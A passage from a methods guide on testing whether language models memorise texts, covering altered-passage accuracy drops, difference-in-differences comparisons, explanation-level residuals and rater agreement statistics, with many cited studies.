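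| Source | Flagged at the lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming problems) | 60 | 30 | 23 |
| The Bible | 42 | 3 | 2 |
| *The New York Times* | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The threshold largely determines whether the Bible looks memorised. Djiré and colleagues chose the thresholds with the help of programming problems published after GPT-4o's release. Those problems may be a poor guide to how the model handles scripture.

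When researchers asked GPT-4o to summarise the samples instead of continuing them, only six of those flagged earlier still looked memorised. They suggest that the input usually contains enough information for a summary, so slight damage to it does little harm. Answering questions about a passage is more like summarising it than continuing it, so a reading test could show no sign of memorisation even if the model could recite the passage.

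Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Learned or Memorized?*, a later study of models that write code, that a large drop in accuracy can also mean the model doesn't know enough to handle the altered version. They found only small drops on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two tests that many researchers suspect have leaked into training data. They take this as a sign that the models may be generalising, but a model that loosely remembers the right answer could also still recall it after slight changes.

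*Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, published in November 2026, considers the opposite prediction, that memory makes a model robust because it can still recognise a familiar item after the text has been damaged. In the main task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The researchers removed all the nouns and calculated how much of each system's above-chance performance remained. With three possible answers, chance is about 33%, so a model that falls from 83% to 58% has kept half.

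The systems that answered directly kept 36% to 72% of their performance on MNLI, an old and widely available test, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool the models of the day. Memorisation of MNLI could explain the difference, but two further experiments point to another explanation.

The researchers searched a public training dataset for the first sentence of each pair. They found 72% of these sentences for the first round of ANLI but only 21% for MNLI, so MNLI, the more robust test, was less exposed. They then compared found and unfound items in 80 ways. Only seven comparisons showed a reliable difference, some in each direction, and about four would be expected by chance. The search could find only exact matches, so it may have missed reworded copies.

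Their stronger evidence comes from new items based on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Of these, 168 imitated MNLI's style and 148 avoided its best-known clues, such as a "not" in sentences that contradict the first one. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the others (37% to 57%). When they instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", the seven models tested this way did better on the items without the clues. The models had evidently used clues in the wording, since they had no memory of these items. Most of the new items had only one human checker, but the pattern was the same in every model.

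A drop in accuracy can also come partly from the model shifting towards one answer. When the MNLI items had no nouns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, up from 52%. Judged by plain accuracy, it kept only 22% of its performance above chance, but the figure was 49% after the researchers corrected for its general preference for each answer. Testers who use yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions should therefore check whether an edit has made the model favour one option.

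The two predictions about memory may each be right, but for different tasks. Continuing a text word for word probably requires a close match with the stored version, while choosing a label may only require the model to recognise the item. A drop in accuracy can therefore mean different things depending on the task. An edit that changes the correct answer is easier to interpret, because a model relying on memory should give the original answer, which is now wrong.

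### Comparing two drops

The strongest design applies the same kinds of edit to familiar and unfamiliar passages and compares the two drops. The drop on unfamiliar passages estimates how much harm the editing does without memory. Here is an invented example:

| Passages | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on altered versions | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 90% | 78% | 12 points |
| Unfamiliar | 84% | 79% | 5 points |

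The extra drop is 12 − 5 = 7 points. Without the unfamiliar passages, a tester might have attributed all 12 points to memory. Statisticians call this comparison a difference in differences.

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, made a similar comparison with exam questions that had no passages. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became correct, in both the public MMLU test and a set of Spanish university entrance questions that had never been published. On average, the models lost 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the unpublished questions. The loss was therefore nearly as large on questions the models were unlikely to have seen.

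The results for four of the models, on the English versions, show both the value of the comparison and one of its weaknesses:

| Model | MMLU | Private questions | Extra drop on MMLU (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84% → 58% | 85% → 69% | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% → 40% | 87% → 53% | 12 |
| o3-mini | 89% → 65% | 92% → 77% | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% → 29% | 52% → 26% | −15 |

The first three models had similar scores on the two unaltered sets, which makes their drops easier to compare. Llama 2 already scored close to chance on MMLU, so it had less accuracy to lose there. Sánchez Salido and colleagues plausibly see the larger drops on MMLU as a sign of contamination, but the two sets also cover different subjects, and the edit may be harder for models to handle in some subjects than in others.

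The comparison assumes that, without memory, the edits would have lowered accuracy equally in both groups. To make this more likely, a tester can match the passages for length, subject, style and type of question, and have the same people edit both groups without knowing which passages are familiar. Close starting scores also help. In the invented example, the edits lowered the model's score on unfamiliar passages from 84 to 79, a loss of about 6% of its correct answers. If the edits alone caused the same percentage loss on familiar passages, the expected drop there would be 5.4 points, and the extra drop would be 6.6 points instead of 7.

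The passages treated as unfamiliar must also be absent from the model's training data, which a recent publication date doesn't guarantee. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) used Wikipedia text from after the models' training as a control, but some of it turned out to contain older text from the models' training data. In an altered-passage test, this kind of overlap would usually make the extra drop on familiar passages too small, because memory would also lower the score on some of the supposedly unfamiliar ones.

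Even a well-matched comparison of familiar and unfamiliar passages measures the whole effect of familiarity, not just recall of the original answer. An edit contradicts what the model learned in training only if the passage is familiar. Some of the extra drop in accuracy on familiar passages may therefore come from refusals, from the model correcting the edit as if it were a mistake, or from prior knowledge no longer helping it understand the passage.

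Counting original answers in both groups helps to separate these causes, because the paired gap should equal the share of original answers when recall is the only cause. Suppose the model gives the original answer for 8% of the altered familiar passages and 2% of the altered unfamiliar ones. The 6-point difference would account for most of the extra drop of 7 points.

The extra drop is also less certain than either of the two drops used to calculate it. For example, a test might have 100 passages in each group, with one question per passage. If 14 answers change from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right in the familiar group, compared with 8 and 3 in the unfamiliar group, the extra drop is 7 points. Its 95% interval runs from about −3 to 17 points, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 passages in each group and the same rates, the interval runs from about 4 to 10 points.

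Testers wouldn't need to match two groups of passages if they could give the same passages to two models, only one of which was trained on them. The *Hubble* project makes this possible for some texts. It trained pairs of models in the same way, except that one model in each pair was also trained on inserted material such as book passages and test items. A tester could give both models the same original and altered passages and compare their drops in accuracy. This isn't an option for most commercial models, because outsiders can't get a second copy trained without the passage.

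## What do explanations show that answers miss?

A model can give the edited answer and still explain it with details from the original passage. In the altered "Silver Blaze" extract, the dog barks, so the correct answer is that the visitor was probably a stranger. A model might answer "a stranger" but add "because the dog stayed silent". A tester who scores only answers would give this response full credit. MemoReason's results can't contain such cases because Tighidet and colleagues told the models to answer without explaining.

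An *explanation-level residual* is a response in which the answer fits the altered passage but the explanation uses details found only in the original. It can indicate that the model has memorised the original, but it can also have several other causes.

### Crossing the answer with the explanation

For each response, the tester asks whether the answer follows the edit and whether the explanation does. There are four outcomes:

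| Answer | Explanation | Example | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Follows the edit | "A stranger, because the dog barked" | The model read the passage, though it may also remember the original |
| Edited | Uses the original | "A stranger, because the dog stayed silent" | Explanation-level residual |
| Original | Follows the edit | "Someone the dog knew, although it barked" | The model saw the edit but kept the remembered conclusion, or reasoned that dogs sometimes bark at friends |
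| Original | Uses the original | "Someone the dog knew, because it stayed silent" | The model recalled the original or overlooked the edit |

The residual in the table is a plain mistake. Saying the dog was silent contradicts the extract, and it doesn't support the answer either, since a dog's silence suggests that it knew the visitor.

Another model might write, "The dog barked, so the visitor wasn't John Straker, the trainer." This reasoning is sound, but Straker's name isn't in the extract. The name is better evidence of memory than a claim that the dog was silent, because a careless reader could miss the barking but couldn't get the name from the extract.

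### What could cause a residual?

A residual has at least six possible causes, and each calls for a different check:

| Possible cause | What happened | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall during reasoning | The model remembered the original scene while working on the altered one | Delete the detail from the reasoning and have the model answer again |
| Explanation composed afterwards | The model settled on an answer, then wrote a familiar justification for it | Ask for the explanation before the answer in one run and after it in another |
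| Reported change | The model noticed the edit and mentioned the original | Ask what the extract says and what the published story says |
| General knowledge | The detail is common in stables or detective stories | Make the same edit in an invented story |
| Leftover cue | The extract still hints at the original detail | Ask people who don't know the story to find support for the detail in the extract |
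| Rating error | The rater misread the explanation or relied on their own memory of the story | Have a second rater judge it without seeing the first verdict |

A model could plausibly recall the original text while reasoning, because writing out related facts helps models remember more. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning let models answer factual questions they could otherwise almost never answer, and that most of the gain came from recalling related facts. Those questions had no passage. With an altered passage, the same process could lead the model to recall the silent dog from the original while reasoning about the barking dog in the altered version.

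A model may also write its justification after it has settled on an answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes one version of this, called post-rationalisation, in which a model answers without regard to its documents and then looks for one to cite. The researchers took statements from answers by Cohere's Command R+, added them to other documents, and checked whether the model now cited those documents. They suspect that post-rationalisation is common.

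Some justifications are false. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) gives an example in which text inserted into a model's reasoning led it to leave Einstein out of an answer about the 20th century. Without the inserted text, about 99% of the model's answers included him. The model explained that he had done most of his work before that century, and the paper classes this explanation as fabricated.

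A model that points out the change to the passage has read it well. It might write, "In Doyle's story the dog is silent, but here it barks, so the visitor was a stranger." This explanation mentions the silence but doesn't treat it as part of the extract, so the tester should count it separately from the other residuals.

Luo and colleagues found similar responses in their test of contradicted facts. They asked models for a justification of two to four sentences before each answer, and had a language model check both the justification and the earlier reasoning for any mention of a conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B were the most likely to point out the conflict and still choose the document's answer. Luo and colleagues consider this a failure because the document was wrong, but the same response would be correct in a reading test where the model is told to follow the passage.

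The number of conflicts a tester finds also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or its justification. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict more often in their reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it more often in the justification. In a second experiment, which used realistic work requests, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. An odd edit will therefore probably produce more reported changes than a subtle one. The models also occasionally flagged a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer, so some reports of a change will be false alarms.

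### When the reasoning and the passage disagree

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, tested directly whether a model's answer follows its reasoning or the passage. They edited each passage by replacing the answer throughout, in one case changing Jimmy Fallon's birthplace, and had a model reason from both the original and the edited version. They then swapped the passages, so that the model had to answer using its reasoning from one version and the text of the other.

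The model answered in one of two ways. It either continued directly from its own reasoning, or received a new request that contained the question, the reasoning and then the passage. The table shows how often the answer followed the current passage:

| Model | HotpotQA, continuing | HotpotQA, new request | MuSiQue, continuing | MuSiQue, new request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.0% | 78.0% | 11.8% | 62.1% |
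| Gemma4-E4B | 13.6% | 74.2% | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14.1% | 60.1% | 10.7% | 40.7% |

A model that continued from outdated reasoning usually repeated the conclusion of that reasoning. The new request helped a lot, and in two of the three models most of the improvement came from putting the passage last.

Although an answer normally agrees with the reasoning before it, these results don't necessarily mean that residuals are rare, because the models relied mostly on the conclusion of the reasoning. When Li and colleagues kept only the last line, two Qwen3 models scored within 2 points of their full-text scores. Removing that line lowered their scores by between 2.9 and 8.5 points. A model could therefore mention the silent dog halfway through its reasoning, end with "so the visitor was a stranger", and give the edited answer.

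The outdated reasoning in this experiment came from another version of the passage, not from the model's memory, so the results don't show how often a remembered detail enters the reasoning. Li and colleagues also kept only pairs in which the reasoning stated the answer from its own passage and not the other one. This makes the comparison cleaner, but it removes cases that someone studying residuals would want to keep, where the reasoning reaches the edited answer but also mentions the original one.

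A tester could use a similar design to find out whether a remembered detail in the model's reasoning affects its answer. The model would receive its own reasoning about the altered passage twice, once intact and once with that detail removed. If the answer is the same both times, it probably didn't depend on the detail.

### Answers that survive a bad explanation

Zhang and Wu (2026), in *What Do Rationales Communicate?*, varied the explanation while keeping the passage and the proposed answer the same. They used 400 questions from three tests that require combining facts. One call to a DeepSeek model proposed an answer and an explanation. A second call checked both against the passage and returned a final answer, with a verdict on whether the passage supported it.

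There were five conditions: no explanation, the original explanation, a harmless paraphrase, an explanation with one key detail swapped, and an explanation that pointed to a different answer. The table shows how often the result was the same in all five:

| Test | Same final answer | Same verdict on support |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 85.5% | 40.5% |
| HotpotQA | 91.0% | 50.0% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 67.0% | 31.0% |

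Final answers were far more stable than verdicts. Paraphrasing the explanation changed at most 4% of the verdicts, while corrupting it changed 34% to 55%.

Part of this difference comes from the design. The prompt supplied an answer, which encouraged the model to repeat it, and also told the model to check the explanation. Without the instruction to check, corrupted explanations changed only 10 to 22% of the verdicts. Answers were still more stable than verdicts in a test on HotpotQA without a proposed answer, where the two kinds of corruption changed 13% and 22% of final answers and 60% and 50% of verdicts.

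Many of the changed verdicts were also reasonable. The model could usually tell a good answer from the bad explanation attached to it. When Zhang and Wu asked for separate verdicts on HotpotQA, it judged that the passage supported the answer in 84 to 90% of the corrupted cases, but that the explanation was faithful to the passage in only 11 to 12%.

The study shows that a correct answer can easily accompany a wrong explanation. It doesn't show that models write such explanations about altered passages, because the researchers put the errors into the explanations and left the passages unchanged. Zhang and Wu also checked 100 uncorrupted explanations, and 11 contained errors that made them unfaithful. Explanations can be wrong even when the passage is unedited, so a tester can't assume that a strange detail came from memory.

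### Drafts and final answers

Reasoning models write a long draft before they respond, and many then add a shorter explanation with the answer. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, tested how closely the final answer follows the draft. They added a different conclusion to the end of a draft, with or without a plausible argument, and checked whether six open models adopted it. The questions came from GPQA and a set of general facts in MMLU.

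Averaged over the different set-ups, QwQ-32B adopted the new conclusion 19.5% of the time on GPQA and 13.4% on MMLU. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output did so 40.8% of the time on GPQA and 81.8% on MMLU. The explanation after the draft also affected the answer. On GPQA, five of the six models changed between 29% and 51% of their answers when they had to answer immediately instead of explaining first. QwQ-32B changed 16%.

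In one case, a draft about Tunisia ended with option B. QwQ-32B chose B when it had to answer at once, but chose A after writing an explanation.

Xiong and colleagues call these departures unfaithful, though they acknowledge that departing from a draft can improve accuracy. A model may be right to ignore an unsupported conclusion. The rates also don't measure how often answers depart from unaltered drafts. Since the questions had no passages, the study can't show whether the draft or the later explanation is more likely to contain details from an original text. It does give a good reason to score the two separately, because the later explanation isn't just a summary of the draft.

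### Wrong steps and right answers in a cipher

An older experiment links mismatches between a model's steps and its answer to memorisation. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4 to decode words in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model wrote out one letter per step and then gave the whole word. Rot-13, a shift of 13 places, is by far the most common shift online, where people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. Rot-4 is much rarer.

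The table shows how many words out of 100 GPT-4 got right even though the letters in its steps didn't spell the correct word:

| Type of word | rot-4 | rot-13 |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, such as "mariner" | 34 | 55 |
| Nonsense strings, such as "xcbrouw" | 1 | 19 |

Wrong steps were somewhat more frequent with rot-13 than with rot-4, but that doesn't explain the difference. When the steps were wrong, the final word was still right 65% of the time for common words in rot-13 and 46% in rot-4. For nonsense strings, it was right 23% of the time in rot-13 and 1% in rot-4.

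Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could decode rot-13 either by following its written steps or by going straight from the coded word to the answer, which it could do because it had seen so much rot-13 in training. The difference between its results on common words and on nonsense shows that guessing also played a part, since a model can correct "marimer" to "mariner" without decoding anything.

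In the cipher test, memory seems to have produced the correct answer even though the written steps were wrong. In an explanation-level residual, by contrast, the answer follows the passage and the remembered material appears in the explanation. The cipher study also concerns a familiar procedure rather than a familiar text, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The study supports only the general point that an answer and the steps written beside it can come from different sources.

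### Has anyone counted residuals?

No published reading-comprehension study seems to have counted explanation-level residuals. The nearest figures come from *CofCA*, in which Wu and colleagues broke each question about a rewritten Wikipedia passage into smaller questions. For 300 questions that required two facts, they recorded whether a model got both smaller questions and the final one right:

| Model | Everything right | Final answer right, but a smaller one wrong | Share of right final answers with a wrong step |
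|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 45.2% | 8.9% | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 36.3% | 8.0% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.3% | 17.7% | 57% |

The last column follows from the other two. Wu and colleagues also looked at 20 correct answers by GPT-4 to questions that required four facts, and found that about four of the 20 had wrong intermediate answers.

These figures are not counts of residuals, because a wrong intermediate answer could be an ordinary misreading, and Wu and colleagues didn't report whether it matched the original Wikipedia passage. They also scored the two-fact questions by exact match, so some intermediate answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently. The figures for GPT-4 add up to 44.3% correct final answers, while the paper's main results give 53.1% for the two-fact questions, so the two analyses must have differed in some way.

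The data could still provide a rough count if someone compared each wrong answer to a smaller question with the original passage and counted the matches. Even then, such an answer isn't quite the same as an explanation the model gave unprompted.

### How to score explanations

Automatic measures of faithfulness aren't a safe substitute for checking whether an explanation contains details from the original passage. They assess whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer, which is a different question. They can also disagree with each other. Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, ranked models' explanations with two such measures and found that the measures could disagree substantially.

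A more direct procedure would be:

1. Before collecting any responses, list the details that appear in the original work but not in the altered passage. Remove any that people guess after reading only the altered passage.
2. Prepare unfamiliar passages in the same way. Write an invented story, alter it, and list the details found only in the unaltered version, which the model never sees.
3. Ask for an answer and a short explanation in the same format every time. Keep any reasoning text separate.
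4. Split each explanation into single statements.
5. Give raters the statements and a mixed, unlabelled list of details from both versions. Don't tell them which version the model read or whether the passage is familiar.
6. Have two raters mark every listed detail that the explanation uses, and note whether it presents the detail as part of the passage or as part of another version.
7. Measure how well the raters agree, then settle their disagreements.
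8. Compare the rate of residuals on familiar passages with the rate on unfamiliar ones.

For "Silver Blaze", the list would include the dog's silence, Straker's name and the curry. The tester should report the name and the curry separately, since they appear in neither version of the extract and a model can't produce them by misreading.

*When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) provides a precedent for splitting responses into single statements. It counts a statement as parametric knowledge if it doesn't follow from the supplied text. That rule is too broad here, because it would also count general knowledge and things the model made up. Listing details of the original passage in advance limits the count to those details.

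Raters should also receive explanations of the unaltered passages. These will contain original details, so including them tests whether the raters can find such details. The raters should preferably not know the story, and neither should the people who check an altered passage.

A language model could do the rating more cheaply, but its knowledge of the story could mislead it, as GPT-4o's knowledge of the facts sometimes did in Sun and colleagues' test. In Zhang and Wu's study, the checking model often accepted corrupted explanations. A human who judged ten of these explanations without knowing the model's verdict accepted only one.

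### Agreement between raters

Zhang and Wu also show how to hide the conditions. Their second human rater saw the question, the passage, the answer and the explanation, but not the model's verdict or the type of explanation. The two human raters agreed on 88% of 50 items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

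A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters here because residuals are probably rare, and raters who mark almost everything "no residual" will agree most of the time by chance alone.

Suppose two raters each find two residuals in 40 explanations, with only one in common. They agree on 38 of the 40 explanations, or 95%, but chance agreement is 90.5%, so kappa is only 0.47. The raters would need to discuss the definition and probably rate new items.

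### How much can two residuals show?

Suppose the raters settle on two residuals among 40 edited answers about familiar passages. The rate is 5%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 17%, so residuals could be rare or could occur in one edited answer out of six. The usual formula, which adds and subtracts about two standard errors, isn't suitable for such small counts because it gives an interval from −2% to 12%, and a rate can't be negative.

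Finding no residuals wouldn't settle the matter either. With none in 40, the interval still extends to about 9%.

The comparison with unfamiliar passages is just as uncertain. Suppose that 40 explanations of familiar passages contain two residuals and 40 explanations of unfamiliar passages contain none. If the two residuals were distributed at random among all 80 explanations, both would be in the familiar group about 25% of the time. The difference is therefore weak evidence that residuals are linked to familiarity.

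With 20 residuals in 400 edited answers, the rate would still be 5%, but the interval would narrow to about 3% to 8%. These calculations assume one question per passage, and the intervals would be wider if several questions shared a passage.

If there are only a few residuals, the tester should print each one in full, next to the altered passage and the matching detail from the original. Readers can then judge whether "the dog stayed silent" is a memory of Doyle's story, a report of the change or a rater's mistake.
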